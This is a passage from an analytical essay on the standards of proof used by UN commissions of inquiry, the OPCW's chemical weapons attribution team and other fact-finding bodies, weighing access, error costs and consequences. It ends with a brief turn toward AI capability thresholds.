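| El Salvador, 1993 | Worked in the country under a peace agreement | More evidence for a finding than against it, as a minimum |
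| Darfur, 2005 | Entered, but the government withheld some records | Reasonable suspicion, for suspects only |
| Gaza flotilla, 2010 | No cooperation from Israel | Members had to feel sure |
| Syria, 2011–12 | Refused | Reasonable suspicion, then reasonable grounds |
| Libya, 2012 | Entered | Balance of probabilities |
| Central African Republic, 2014 | Entered, but some areas were too dangerous | Reasonable grounds |
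| North Korea, 2014 | Refused | Reasonable grounds |
| Eritrea, 2015 | Refused | Reasonable grounds |
| Myanmar, 2018 | Refused | Reasonable grounds |
| South Sudan, 2019 | Investigators worked on site | Reasonable grounds |

Darfur is at most a weak counterexample. The commission gained access and still used the lowest standard in the table, but it applied that standard to suspects, so little can be inferred about how access affects the standard for events.

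El Salvador's commission fits the argument from lack of access. It could work in the country, and both sides had agreed to cooperate, so a relatively high standard was practical. But it counts against the claim that weak powers require a standard below the balance of probabilities, because this commission could not act as a court either.

The flotilla mission is the clearest counterexample, although Israel's refusal to cooperate hindered it less than Syria's refusal hindered the Syria commission, because the raid took place on ships at sea and the surviving passengers could describe it after they returned home.

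The best evidence that access affects the standard of proof comes from comparing the commissions on Libya and Syria. Their early 2012 reports came out within weeks of each other, but only the Libya commission could enter the country, and it used the stricter standard. Access may explain the difference, but neither commission gave it as the reason, and one pair of cases is weak evidence.

Leaving Darfur aside, six of the ten bodies fit the argument and three do not, but the date predicts the standard better than access does. The five most recent commissions in the table all used reasonable grounds, although only two of the five gained access. Ali and colleagues found the same standard in every mission report they examined, from 2015 to 2020. Access may therefore explain some of the differences before 2014, but it cannot explain why the standard stayed the same after that while access continued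 to vary.

The argument may still be right about what commissions *should* do. Perhaps those that gained access should have chosen stricter standards. OHCHR had allowed for this in 2015 when it linked the standard to the information available. But a commission that has worked freely inside a country needs some other justification for using reasonable grounds.

### Satellite images, online video and remote interviews

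A government that closes its borders can hide less than it once could. The Syria commission interviewed people inside the country by Skype and telephone. According to Harwood, the commission on Eritrea used satellite images to locate many detention facilities, and the commission on North Korea used them to confirm that prison camps existed.

Satellite images are particularly good for measuring destruction. The Myanmar mission compared images of northern Rakhine State from before and after the attacks. Together with witness accounts, the images established that Rohingya areas across three townships had been deliberately destroyed, mostly by fire. Ali and colleagues also report that the South Sudan commission used images to estimate that fighting had damaged or destroyed about 7,345 structures in parts of Unity State, more than investigators on the ground could easily have counted.

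Online videos can capture details that satellites cannot. In 2019 a UN commission reported on Israel's use of force against Palestinian demonstrators at the fence between Gaza and Israel. Its videos showed that some people were shot while standing well away from the fence, and that journalists were wearing clearly marked press jackets. According to one member, about 95 per cent of the videos came from social media, and the commission checked videos against at least three witness statements.

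Those checks were necessary because people also put misleading videos online. The same commission found that Israeli officials had relied on an edited interview with a Palestinian medic who had since died. She had spoken of acting as a human shield for injured demonstrators, but the edited version made it seem that she wanted to shield Hamas. Convincing fakes are now much easier to make.

Remote evidence also has gaps that better imaging will not fill, since a satellite can show a burned village but not the order to burn it. The North Korea commission asked governments with more advanced satellites for sharper images of the camps and did not get them, apparently for security reasons. The commission also turned down offers of mobile phone contact with witnesses inside the country because a call could have endangered them. A government that punishes people for talking to investigators can therefore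 obstruct an inquiry even where the technology works.

Interviews with people who have fled can also give an unrepresentative picture of a country. Eritrea complained that most of the allegations against it came from 550 anonymous refugees who did not represent Eritreans in general. The government had itself refused to let the commission interview anyone else, but people who flee a country probably have worse experiences of it than those who stay. This matters if a commission wants to estimate how common torture is, but much less if it wants to know whether guards tortured prisoners in a particular building, because a few reliable former prisoners can establish that.

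The argument from lack of access has therefore weakened for findings about visible events, such as shelling, burning and public shootings. It remains fairly strong for findings about intentions, orders and what happens inside prisons. A commission could apply the balance of probabilities to events it can see from outside and state a lower degree of confidence in its conclusions about responsibility.

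Commissions have not raised the standard of proof as their evidence has improved. Ali and colleagues chose reports from missions that had used digital evidence, and every one of those missions still applied "reasonable grounds". If poor evidence had been the main reason for the standard, we would expect some of them to have raised it.

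## The argument that commissions are not courts

If commissions kept the reasonable grounds standard even as their evidence improved, the justification may be what happens after a finding. A criminal court's mistake can send an innocent person to prison, whereas a commission only publishes a report. A prosecutor may take up that report, and a court can then examine the accusations properly. On this view, a commission's mistakes do less harm than a court's, so a commission does not need to be as sure.

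This argument would apply even to a commission with subpoena powers, visas and plenty of time, and commissions have often relied on it. The Darfur commission wrote that it was assessing suspects to "pave the way for future investigations" and was not making final judgements of guilt. Harwood notes that the commission on North Korea called itself "neither a judicial body nor a prosecutor". In the *Mapping Exercise*, the Congo team reasoned that because it was gathering basic information, the level of evidence it needed was "naturally lesser" than in a criminal case. But the team did not explain how much less evidence it needed, or why.

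### The cost of each error

Decision theory gives a way to work this out. Let *W* be the cost of a wrongful finding, *M* the cost of a missed finding, and *p* the probability that the event happened. If the commission makes the finding, the chance that it is wrong is 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*. If the commission stays silent, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Making the finding is the better choice when silence would cost more:

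*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, which is the same as *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

The American law professor John Kaplan derived an equivalent rule for criminal trials in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968), and many later writers on standards of proof have started from it.

| Relative cost of the errors | Make the finding if its probability is above |
|---|---|
| A missed finding is four times as bad as a wrongful one | 20 per cent |
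| Both are equally bad | 50 per cent |
| A wrongful finding is nine times as bad as a missed one | 90 per cent |

The balance of probabilities is the right standard when a false finding is as bad as a missed one. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies that a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above about 91 per cent.

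Under the formula, the threshold depends on how much harm a wrongful finding does compared with a missed finding. A commission's defenders instead compare a wrongful finding with a wrongful conviction, which leaves a gap in their argument. Suppose a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and a commission's wrongful finding does a fifth as much harm as a wrongful conviction. If a missed finding is as bad as a wrongful acquittal, *W* is twice *M* and the commission should be at least 67 per cent sure. That is much lower than a criminal court's standard but higher than the balance of probabilities. To justify a standard below 50 per cent, a commission has to show that a missed finding would do more harm than a wrongful one.

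The formula also assumes that both costs can be measured on one scale, although nobody knows how many ruined careers are as bad as one unreported massacre. It requires an estimate of *p*, which a commission that has heard only one side may be unable to give. It treats each finding separately, although one false report of a massacre can discredit the true ones. It also leaves out how the standard affects behaviour, an omission that the legal economist Louis Kaplow has criticised. For example, a government that expects a commission to condemn it on thin evidence has little reason to cooperate.

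The formula also covers only two choices, making the finding or staying silent, but a commission can report a suspicion instead. Suppose that stating a false accusation as fact and staying silent about a true one each do 10 units of harm. Reporting the accusation as a suspicion does 3 units either way, because it does some harm to an innocent army and puts less pressure on a guilty one. To minimise expected harm, the commission should say nothing if the probability that the accusation is true is below 30 per cent, report a suspicion between 30 and 70 per cent, and state a fact above that. This supports grading findings, as El Salvador's commission did.

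### When no court follows

A commission's finding is preliminary only if another body later examines the matter, and often none does. The commissions on North Korea and Eritrea both recommended that the Security Council refer those situations to the ICC, but it never did. The Council did refer Darfur, on 31 March 2005, about two months after the commission reported, and the Secretary-General passed on the sealed list of suspects within days. Even so, the ICC did not convict anyone over Darfur until October 2025.

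The threshold depends heavily on the chance of a later trial. Suppose a missed finding does 10 units of harm, and a wrongful finding does 5 if a court soon corrects it but 40 if nobody ever does. If correction is certain, the commission needs to be only 33 per cent sure. If courts correct just one wrongful finding in ten, the average harm from a wrongful finding rises to 36.5 units and the threshold to 78 per cent. A commission that expects no trial should therefore require much more certainty than one working alongside a prosecutor.

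Even a trial may not correct a mistaken finding. Suppose a commission has reasonable grounds to believe that a colonel ordered a massacre, and judges later acquit him because they have a reasonable doubt. The commission's finding may still meet its own lower standard, so the acquittal does not refute it. An acquittal therefore can't overturn a finding nearly as clearly as a conviction can confirm one. The commission has also usually dissolved by the time of the verdict, so nobody is left to amend its report.

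Criminal courts also try people, not states, so no criminal court will decide whether a commission was right to find a government responsible for torture. The ICJ can do so, but only if it has jurisdiction and another state brings a case.

The argument works better for a confidential referral, such as the Darfur commission's sealed list of suspects, because a prosecutor can check a weak accusation and drop it but may never look for a crime that nobody has reported.

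Commissions sometimes write with more finality than a preliminary finding allows. In its United Nations report, the Darfur commission left it to a competent court to decide whether any individual official had genocidal intent, yet concluded outright that Sudan's government "has not pursued a policy of genocide". It also referred to "the crimes they undeniably committed" when discussing 14 Janjaweed suspects, although it had to show only that they could reasonably be suspected. Ordinary readers might not know to discount such language, as a prosecutor would.

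Harwood suggests that commissions specify which elements of a crime they have assessed. A commission could say that it had established that the killings took place but not what the killers intended. ICC judges have taken a similar approach when authorising investigations before there was a suspect, considering the physical elements of crimes against humanity and leaving the mental elements for later.

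### How prosecutors and others use findings

Later bodies sometimes build on a commission's findings instead of starting afresh. *Limitations of Using Fact-Finding Reports in Criminal Proceedings* (Jacobs, 2020) examines the ICC Prosecutor's 2019 request to investigate crimes against the Rohingya. Nearly 500 of the request's 775 footnotes cited reports by fact-finding bodies or civil society groups, as did nearly half the footnotes in the judges' decision to grant it. Jacobs, a trial lawyer at the ICC, complains that neither the Prosecutor nor the judges explained much about how they had assessed those reports.

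Opening an investigation doesn't require strong evidence, so relying on reports at that stage is reasonable. But a mistake can gain authority as it passes from one body to the next. Most reports conceal witnesses' names, so a prosecutor cannot easily tell whether two reports that agree are based on the same witness. Jacobs mentions one person in the refugee camps at Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, whom investigators interviewed 19 times.

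ICC judges have been more sceptical later in proceedings. In the trial of the Congolese militia leader Mathieu Ngudjolo, they noted that human rights investigators prepare their reports without hearing both sides, sometimes rely on hearsay and withhold the identity of their sources. In 2013 pre-trial judges adjourned the case against Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Côte d'Ivoire, because the Prosecutor had relied heavily on press articles and reports by private organisations. They later confirmed the charges, but trial judges acquitted him in 2019, after he had spent more than seven years in detention. The acquittal does not prove that the reports were false, and the judges were not criticising a UN commission. But the case shows that a court can take years to test accusations while the accused remains in detention.

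Findings can also harm people without a prosecution. Harwood cites a warning that publicly identifying people can damage their reputations, careers and political prospects, and governments may use findings to support sanctions. A commission's letter to someone can even affect their later criminal liability. In January 2014 the chair of the North Korea commission wrote to the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, warning that he might be responsible for international crimes. Such a letter could help a prosecutor prove that a leader knew about his subordinates' crimes and failed to stop them.

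These consequences are also much of the reason for making findings. If nobody acted on a commission's report, a false finding would do little harm, and so would leaving out a true one. A defender of a low standard cannot claim both that findings are too weak to hurt the innocent and that the world urgently needs them. Both kinds of error usually become more harmful as a report's influence grows.

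### Rwanda's objection to the Congo mapping report

The dispute over OHCHR's mapping exercise in the Democratic Republic of the Congo centred on the harm a false accusation could do. A draft leaked in August 2010 raised the possibility that Rwanda's army and its Congolese rebel allies had committed genocide against Hutu refugees in 1996 and 1997. The accusation was particularly sensitive because the movement that governed Rwanda had ended the genocide of the Tutsi in 1994. Rwanda threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers from Sudan.

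In its official comments, the Government of Rwanda (2010) argued that accusing a country of genocide is no less serious in public debate than in a courtroom. Stephen Wilkinson understood Rwanda to mean that such allegations require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Rwanda did not name the standard it wanted in the passage on the standard of proof, but it made clear that "reasonable suspicion" was too low. It pointed out that this was the lowest standard in American law, and elsewhere complained of the "lowest imaginable evidentiary standard".

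The Government of Rwanda also objected that the same people had chosen the standard, collected the evidence and decided whether it met that standard, without consulting the accused governments. It claimed that Congolese organisations had supplied many of the original documents and then introduced the team to the witnesses who confirmed them. If so, some of the corroboration was not independent, which would be a problem under any standard of proof. Rwanda's claim that the organisations were politically biased is harder to assess, because Rwanda had an obvious interest in discrediting them.

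Rwanda argued that it could not have intended to destroy the Hutu because it had brought some 1.5 million Hutu refugees home from Congo. Their return is relevant evidence but not conclusive, because genocide can involve an intent to destroy only part of a group. The mapping team had itself written that the refugees' return might make a court hesitate to find a genocidal plan.

Rwanda was right that a false accusation of genocide does more harm than a false accusation of looting, but failing to report a real genocide also does more harm than failing to report real looting. If the gravity of the crime triples both the harm of a false accusation (*W*) and the harm of failing to report (*M*), the threshold becomes 3*W* / (3*W* + 3*M*), which still equals *W* / (*W* + *M*). Gravity justifies a stricter standard only if it increases the harm of a false accusation by a larger factor than the harm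 of failing to report.

Two features of the Congo case suggest that silence about genocide would have done less harm there than in Darfur. The killings were more than a decade old, so silence in 2010 could not have endangered those refugees, whereas silence about Darfur in 2005 could have left people in danger. The team had also classified most of the crimes it documented as crimes against humanity and war crimes, according to Human Rights Watch (2010), so leaving out genocide would have removed a legal label without hiding the massacres. The victims' families might reasonably care about the label, but omitting it would do less harm than omitting the killings.

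This supports using a stricter standard of proof for applying the label than for finding that the events occurred. It could also have justified the 2025 Gaza commission's stricter test for genocidal intent. But staying silent does more harm while the killing continues, because states have a duty to prevent genocide.

The mapping team left the question of genocide to a court. Even the leaked draft, as quoted by the Congo Research Group, made the classification depend on proof "before a competent court". The group's *Mapping Released and Welcomed by DRC Government* (2010) reports that a legal review then made the allegations more cautious, and that the published version included reasons why the killings might not have been genocide.

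The careful wording made the report more accurate, but gave Rwanda only limited protection. Most people who heard about the report probably remembered that the UN had raised the question of genocide, but not the conditions attached. Rwanda also had no obvious way to clear its name. The ICC cannot try crimes committed before July 2002, and no international court has ruled on whether the attacks were genocide. A commission that leaves a question to a court should at least say whether any court could answer it.

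### Naming suspects

A false accusation is particularly harmful when it names a person. A government has diplomats to answer accusations, and blame for an army's crimes falls on many people. But a major whom the UN wrongly names as a murderer may have no lawyer, no access to the evidence and nowhere to appeal.

The Darfur commission identified 51 suspects but withheld their names. According to its United Nations report, they were 10 senior officials in the central government, 17 local officials, 14 members of the Janjaweed, 7 rebels and 3 officers of a foreign army. The commission gave three reasons for putting the names in a sealed file:

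- *Due process.* People under criminal investigation have rights, including the right to remain silent and to have a lawyer. The commission thought that publishing the names could deprive the suspects of these rights, and that the world's media might treat them as guilty.
- *The commission's limited role.* It had no powers of investigation or prosecution. It had promised most interviewees confidentiality, so it kept careful accounts of what they said instead of taking signed statements. This was enough to tell a prosecutor whom to investigate, but publishing the names would have been a misuse of the material.
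- *The safety of witnesses.* The suspects could often have worked out who had spoken to the commission, and might "intimidate, harass or even kill them".

A higher standard of proof would not have solved all of these problems. Even if the commission had been certain that a colonel was guilty, publishing his name might have endangered the witnesses against him, and he would still have deserved a chance to reply. The UN's principles for combating impunity, which Harwood cites, require commissions to corroborate the information against people and give them a chance to respond before naming them publicly.

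Secrecy did limit the harm of a mistake. An innocent man on the sealed list might face an investigation, but his neighbours would not learn that the UN suspected him. The commission also kept weaker cases off the list of 51. If only one eyewitness had identified someone as taking part in or leading a Janjaweed attack, the name went into the separate file of evidence instead.

The Guinea commission published nine names in two groups. It identified three leaders, including the president, as suspected perpetrators whose involvement a court should examine, and six others whose involvement needed further investigation. This was fairer than a single list, but the six still had to live with being named in a UN report on a massacre when the commission had only called for further investigation of them.

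Publishing the names did let victims and journalists check whether Guinea was genuinely pursuing those most responsible, which a sealed list would have prevented. Harwood explains that the ICC Prosecutor was monitoring the same question and took the indictment of several people on the list as a sign that Guinea was doing so.

Other commissions looked for compromises. The South Sudan commission identified suspects by position, including eight lieutenant generals and three state governors, but did not name them. This protects a suspect only if enough people hold the same position. A country has few state governors, so journalists can probably narrow down the candidates quickly.

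In 2015, after four years of investigating, the Syria commission reconsidered its sealed list. It wrote that withholding the names any longer would "reinforce the impunity" it had been created to combat, and that publishing them might deter further crimes. In the formula's terms, the commission thought the harm from silence had grown. But without a court, an innocent person on the list would have nowhere to clear his name, so the harm from a mistake had grown too. By 2018 the commission still had not published the names, though it had shared information with states willing to prosecute. This was sensible because it made trials more likely without exposing everyone on the list.

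### One standard for incidents, patterns and persons

The Darfur commission agreed at the outset that its methods should suit each of its tasks, which makes sense because the harm from an error depends on the task. If missing a suspect is four times as bad as referring an innocent person to a prosecutor in confidence, the commission can list anyone it considers more than 20 per cent likely to be guilty. For an incident with no named perpetrator, the threshold is 50 per cent if a wrongful finding and a missed one are equally bad. If publicly naming an innocent person is nine times as bad as leaving out a guilty one, the threshold for naming is 90 per cent. The exact figures are debatable, but using the same threshold for all three tasks would be hard to defend.

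A commission can be much surer of a pattern than of any incident in it. Suppose it investigates 30 attacks on villages and is 60 per cent sure, in each case, that the army was responsible. If the cases are independent, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that the army carried out at least ten of the attacks. The commission could then report repeated attacks by the army with great confidence.

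But the cases may not be independent. Jacobs cites an account in which early investigators at Cox's Bazar hired local guides from the same small pool, and so kept describing events in the same three to five areas. If the guides had led them to unreliable witnesses, many of their conclusions could have been wrong for the same reason. A commission should therefore check how it found its witnesses, as well as whether their accounts agree, before relying on the number of incidents.

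A commission may establish a pattern of attacks and still learn little about who was responsible. The UN's Darfur commission concluded in its report that the attacks must have been centrally planned, given their scale and consistency. Yet it found enough material to list only two people as suspected planners, both local officials. If it had required the same high certainty about individuals as about the pattern, it might have had no planners to refer to the prosecutor. If it had described the plan as only a reasonable suspicion, readers could not have known how much surer it was of the plan than of the planners.

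## The same standard where findings have direct consequences

If commissions can use a low standard of proof because little follows automatically from their reports, a body whose findings lead more directly to action should use a higher one. Three examples test this argument. A finding by a team of chemical weapons investigators contributed to Syria losing its vote in a treaty organisation. The UN Secretary-General keeps a list of armies and armed groups suspected of sexual violence, and being listed can lead to sanctions. Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, investigated whether a rebel group in the Philippines had broken its promise not to use landmines.

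### The chemical weapons team's standard

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans these weapons. In Syria, its fact-finding mission determined whether chemical weapons had been used, and from June 2019 its Investigation and Identification Team tried to establish who had used them.

The team's first report, issued in April 2020 (OPCW, 2020), covered three attacks in March 2017 on Ltamenah, a town near the front line north of Hama. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian air force jets dropped sarin bombs there on 24 and 30 March, and that a Syrian helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on the town's hospital on 25 March. The attacks affected at least 106 people, including a surgeon who was exposed to the chlorine while operating and died a few hours later.

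The team described its standard in three ways that are not quite consistent. It required information that would allow an ordinarily prudent person to "reasonably believe" that someone was involved. It then wrote that an objective observer would reasonably *conclude* that a violation had taken place, which sounds stricter. In a footnote, it called the standard "akin to" reasonable suspicion, which is more lenient.

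It gave three reasons for its choice:

- *Common practice.* The team cited eleven earlier inquiries, including those on Darfur and Myanmar. It did not cite the 2012 Libya commission, which used the balance of probabilities, or the flotilla mission, whose members had to feel sure.
- *Later proceedings.* The team was identifying suspects whom courts could investigate further, and it compared its standard with the tests for an arrest.
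- *The treaty.* The OPCW's staff must tell its Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, about any "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties" over a country's compliance.

The duty under the treaty is the most interesting of these reasons, because no commission of inquiry has such a duty. But it supports reporting that a doubt exists, and the team went further when it attributed three attacks to the Syrian air force.

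The team could not compel anyone to give evidence, and Syria refused to recognise it or let it in, even though the Security Council had ordered Syria in 2013 to give the OPCW immediate access to any site or person it asked for. The team did not use either problem to justify the standard, and it decided to draw no inference from Syria's refusal. It interviewed 20 people and received information from 16 governments.

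### Sarin from Syria's own ingredients

The team also had physical evidence that most commissions lack. Syria made sarin by mixing two components shortly before use. The main one is a chemical called DF, and how it is made affects which impurities end up in the sarin. The OPCW had samples from Syria's DF stockpile, so it could test whether the sarin at Ltamenah matched them.

Three laboratories analysed five of these samples. One laboratory then made sarin from two of them and, for comparison, from its own DF. The OPCW reported that the chemicals from these experiments correlated strongly with those found at Ltamenah. The team knew of no other government or group that had made sarin of this type.

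The match with Syria's stockpile did not rule out that someone had stolen or planted the sarin. Syria said that armed groups staged chemical attacks to turn world opinion against it, so the team examined that explanation in detail. Investigators had recovered two filling plugs and part of a mixing paddle from the 30 March attack. Specialists identified them as pieces of an M4000, a bomb that only Syria built. All three were hard to open and had traces of sarin chemistry inside, which would have been hard to add later. Theft was also less likely because Syria had repeatedly claimed that its chemical stockpile was always under its full control.

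The team concluded that only its explanation could reasonably account for the information. That is the only-reasonable-inference rule, which is much stricter than reasonable suspicion. The team was also stricter than its stated standard when it considered who gave the orders. It wrote that such attacks happen only on orders from the highest levels of the armed forces, but it declined to draw conclusions about the specific chain of command. A body that needed only a reasonable suspicion could probably have gone further.

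The evidence for the chlorine attack was weaker. Chlorine has many ordinary uses, and no single chemical proves that someone released it as a gas. A medical expert could not say with high confidence, from the records alone, that chlorine had caused the patients' symptoms, and the team could not retrieve the cylinder. The team relied more on witnesses, video, flight data and the fact that the Syrian government's opponents had no aircraft in the area. This evidence may well be enough, but the team used "reasonable grounds to believe" for all three attacks, so a reader of the summary cannot tell that the sarin findings had much stronger laboratory support.

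### From the finding to the suspension

Only the member states, not the team, could decide that Syria had broken the treaty, and they took a year to do so. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the gaps in the stockpile declaration it had made on joining the treaty. In October the OPCW's Director-General reported that Syria had done none of these things.

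On 21 April 2021 the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote, suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions (DW, *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog*). The organisation had never suspended a member's rights before (Quinn and Masterson, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, 2021).

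The 90-day deadline was only partly a second test of the finding. An innocent Syria could not have met the first demand, because it would have had no such sites to declare. The third demand was a fairer test, because inspectors had been finding gaps in Syria's declaration since 2014, long before the team existed. The Conference also cited an earlier joint investigation in which the UN and the OPCW had blamed Syria for other attacks. The suspension therefore did not depend on the Ltamenah finding alone.

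In *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties first condemned attacks that investigators had "reasonable grounds to believe" Syria carried out. Two paragraphs later, it wrote that Syria's use of these weapons "establishes" that Syria had failed to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons. The delegates may have been convinced by the evidence as a whole, but they did not explain why the second statement was more certain than the first.

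According to TASS, Syria's representative called the reports behind the decision false and their conclusions "fabricated and misconceived". The Russian Federation (2021) called the decision "a black day" for the organisation. Before the vote, 46 delegations had called the proposed suspension balanced because Syria could still speak at meetings (OPCW, 2021). That defends the severity of the suspension, but Syria was disputing the accuracy of the findings. The better answer to Syria is the team's work on the bomb fragments, published a year earlier. The team kept the detailed sarin analysis confidential, but any member state could ask to see it, so governments that doubted the finding could check it.

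Syria and Russia's best argument was probably that Syria lost its vote without a chance to contest the evidence in court, but neither made it in these statements. The team had compared its standard with the test for an arrest, and a person under arrest gets that chance before a court imposes a penalty. Syria had refused several invitations to give its side, which weakens the complaint, but a government that cooperated fully would have had no trial either.

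### The same standard after Assad

The team has published four more reports. They blamed the Syrian air force for chlorine attacks on Kafr Zeita in 2016 and on Saraqib and Douma in 2018, and the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack on Marea in 2015. The Douma attack killed 43 people. Syria's government dismissed the Saraqib report too as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*.

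The OPCW's January report on Kafr Zeita (2026) is a good test of the argument from lack of access. After President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, the new government gave the team full access to the country and handed over original documents. The team collected 53 witness statements and had specialists simulate more than 40,000 paths the chlorine cylinder could have taken. It kept the reasonable grounds standard, which it said fact-finding bodies had "consistently adopted", an overstatement given how much the early commissions varied. The new access came late in the investigation, and security problems kept the team from visiting Kafr Zeita itself. Still, the team did not consider whether better access called for a stricter standard.

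Assad's fall also allowed a partial check on the 2020 finding. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records that in May 2026 inspectors found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets that Syria had never declared. Some of the bombs match those used at Ltamenah, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Russia remained sceptical. Its delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame and thought the organisation had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

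The discovery confirms that Syria's declaration was incomplete, which the Conference had inferred in 2021. It also makes the team's explanation of the Ltamenah bombing more likely, because Syria had claimed that it no longer had any such bombs, but it does not prove who was responsible. The low standard did not lead to an obvious mistake in this case. But the team had gathered far more evidence than the standard required, so the case is weak support for acting on findings that barely meet it.

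Syria regained its rights for reasons that had little to do with evidence. The 2021 decision required it to meet all three demands first, and in May 2026 the OPCW reported that it had still met none. Syria's new ambassador doubted that a completely accurate declaration would ever be possible, partly because Israel had bombed some of the sites (Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). Even a cooperative government might therefore never have met the terms. The Conference had already allowed the Executive Council to set them aside, and on 9 July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*), citing a "significant change in circumstances" (DW). The finding against the old government stood, but member states no longer saw a reason to punish the new government for it.

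### Parties "credibly suspected" of sexual violence

The Security Council chose an even lower standard for its list of parties to armed conflicts. *Resolution 1960*, from December 2010, encouraged the Secretary-General to name in his annual reports the armies and armed groups "credibly suspected" of rape and other sexual violence. According to PeaceWomen, which follows the Council's work on women and conflict, the annexed list covers parties with a pattern of such violence, and the Council modelled it on an existing list for crimes against children.

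The Council intended to use the list as a basis for action, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Text Requesting Detailed Information on Suspected Perpetrators* (2010). Such action can include sanctions, such as freezing a commander's assets or banning him from travelling. But the Secretary-General cannot impose sanctions himself. A sanctions committee made up of all Council members has to agree to each name under its own criteria.

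"Credibly suspected" is a defensible standard here because the list claims only suspicion. Listing an army means that the UN has credible reasons to suspect it, which is true even if the army later turns out to be innocent. The resolution also provides for removing parties from the list, so mistakes can be corrected. Appearing on a UN list of suspected rapists is still serious for an army, and most newspaper readers will not pay much attention to the word "credibly".

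Since 2015 the UN has barred national forces that repeatedly appear on the list from serving as its peacekeepers, a consequence that requires no sanctions committee. Suspicion alone seems enough here, because peacekeepers live among people who have few means of protecting themselves from them. This makes the ban the hardest case for the view that direct consequences always require strong proof. If sending a guilty force is four times as bad as excluding an innocent one, the error-cost formula supports excluding any force that is more than 20 per cent likely to be guilty, though the same suspicion would be a poor reason to freeze a colonel's bank account.

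The Secretary-General has not treated lack of access as a reason to list parties on weaker evidence. In August 2025, António Guterres warned Israel and Russia that he might list their forces in his next report. He said they had denied access to UN monitors, which made it hard to establish patterns of sexual violence definitively. The warning made his concern public without listing their forces and gave both governments time to respond.

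### The landmine promise in the Philippines

Geneva Call asks armed groups to make promises that only states can make by treaty. In 2000 the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which was fighting the Philippine government on the southern island of Mindanao, signed Geneva Call's pledge to give up anti-personnel mines. After fighting flared up in 2008, the MILF was accused of breaking the pledge.

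Geneva Call led an investigation from 17 to 26 November 2009, with help from both the government and the MILF (Geneva Call, 2009). The three investigators came from Geneva Call, a mine-clearance charity and the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body of experts on the laws of war (The Philippines, 2010). They required proof beyond reasonable doubt, even though they were not a court and had no power to compel evidence, which are the usual arguments for a low standard.

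Geneva Call's *Investigation in the Philippines finds evidence of AP mine use* (2010) reported that someone had used mines but that the mission had not established the MILF's responsibility. The investigators did see substantial grounds for thinking the MILF might have been involved. Under "reasonable grounds to believe", they might well have found that the MILF had broken its promise. If the MILF did break it, the standard the investigators used led them to miss the violation.

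Geneva Call probably had good reasons to accept that risk. It cannot force anyone to sign a pledge or admit investigators, so it needs armed groups to trust it, and a false accusation could have destroyed that trust in other countries too. The timing was also delicate. GMA News reports that Geneva Call presented the results at an MILF camp, where its president expressed hope for the peace talks between the MILF and the new Philippine president.

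The high standard would have been much harder to defend if the investigators had published only their conclusion, because readers could easily have mistaken a bare statement that they had not established responsibility for an acquittal. The investigators also reported their remaining suspicion, which gave the MILF a reason to check its own units and outsiders a reason to keep watching.

### Separating the finding from the consequence

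The Geneva Call case had the strictest standard of the three but formally the mildest consequence, since the organization could do little more than announce that the MILF had broken its commitment.

| Body | Access | Standard | Possible consequence | Who decides on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons team, 2020 | Refused | Reasonable grounds | Loss of voting rights | Member states |
| Resolution 1960 list | Varies | Credible suspicion | Sanctions | Security Council and its committees |
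| Geneva Call mission, 2009 | Both sides helped | Beyond reasonable doubt | Public report of a broken promise | Geneva Call |

The last column may explain this. Geneva Call obtained the promise, led the investigation and published the result, so a mistaken finding would do damage without anyone else having to act on it. The chemical weapons team and the Secretary-General could rely on others to decide on penalties. Access would also explain the pattern, because only Geneva Call had the help of both sides, and three cases are too few to tell the two explanations apart. But access did not lead the chemical weapons team to change its standard in 2026.

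The advantage of a separate political decision is that governments can choose a penalty that fits how sure they are, wait for more evidence, or lift the penalty when circumstances change, as they did for Syria. They can also accept that a finding is correct but decide that acting on it would do more harm than good, which is a judgement an investigator should not have to make while deciding who dropped a bomb.

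Having governments vote on whether to act on findings protects against factual mistakes only if the governments look at the evidence. Suppose investigators make 100 findings, each 60 per cent likely to be true, so about 40 are false. If governments vote with their allies and act on half of the findings regardless of the evidence, they will punish about 30 guilty parties and 20 innocent ones. They impose fewer wrongful penalties than if they had acted on every finding, but 40 per cent of the penalties are still wrongful. If they instead examine the evidence and act on 50 of the true findings and 10 of the false ones, that share falls to about 17 per cent.

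States in political bodies often vote with their allies. They can also block action on a true finding, as Russia and China did when they vetoed the referral of Syria to the ICC. A low standard of proof that depends on a later vote may therefore lead to both wrongful penalties and unpunished crimes.

A low standard of proof can be acceptable for findings with direct consequences if the body claims no more than it knows and suspicion is enough to justify the consequence, as when a suspected army is kept out of peacekeeping. If the consequence is a penalty, the people deciding whether to impose it need to see how strong the evidence is, hear the accused party's answer and be free to refuse. The OPCW's members could do most of this in 2021, but the team had used the same phrase for three findings of unequal strength, which made the evidence harder to judge. Where a rule makes the consequence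 automatic, as it might for an AI capability threshold, nobody can correct the finding before it takes effect, so the standard of proof has to be high enough to justify the consequence.

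## How AI capability thresholds are declared met today

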